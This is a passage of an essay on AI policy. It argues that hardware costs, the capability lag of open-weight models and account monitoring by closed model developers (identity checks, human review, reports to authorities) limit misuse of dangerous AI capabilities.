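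Expensive hardware can also delay people who insist on privacy. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that properly assessing the risk of an open-weight Mythos requires knowing what it takes to build and run a model of that size. The lag may be up to about a year for someone limited to a gaming computer.

Closed models also let developers detect plots, even if the models are no better than open ones, as long as the plotter uses them. A plotter who is refused can turn to an open-weight model, whereas a report to the police may end the plot. Clymer and colleagues' example includes identity checks that make it harder to open a new account, and human reviewers who report the worst cases to the authorities. Anthropic likewise reported the accounts in the bioweapons case covered by CBS News. A careful plotter would avoid a monitored service, so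 detection works best against people who don't expect monitoring.

Finally, the lag applies separately to each new capability. Suppose closed models gain a new dangerous capability every two months, and an open-weight model matches each one six months later. After two years, closed models have 12 such capabilities. Anyone can download a model with nine of them, while safeguards still restrict misuse of the newest three. Defenders would have to adapt to all 12, with six months' warning for each.

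This could change if further improvements in a model stop making it more useful for a particular skill. Pilz and colleagues point out that followers then catch up. Open-weight models may already be near that point in finding common software flaws. Closed developers would then have no better version of the skill to protect, though Pilz and colleagues note that companies with more computers could still run many more copies of their models for defence.
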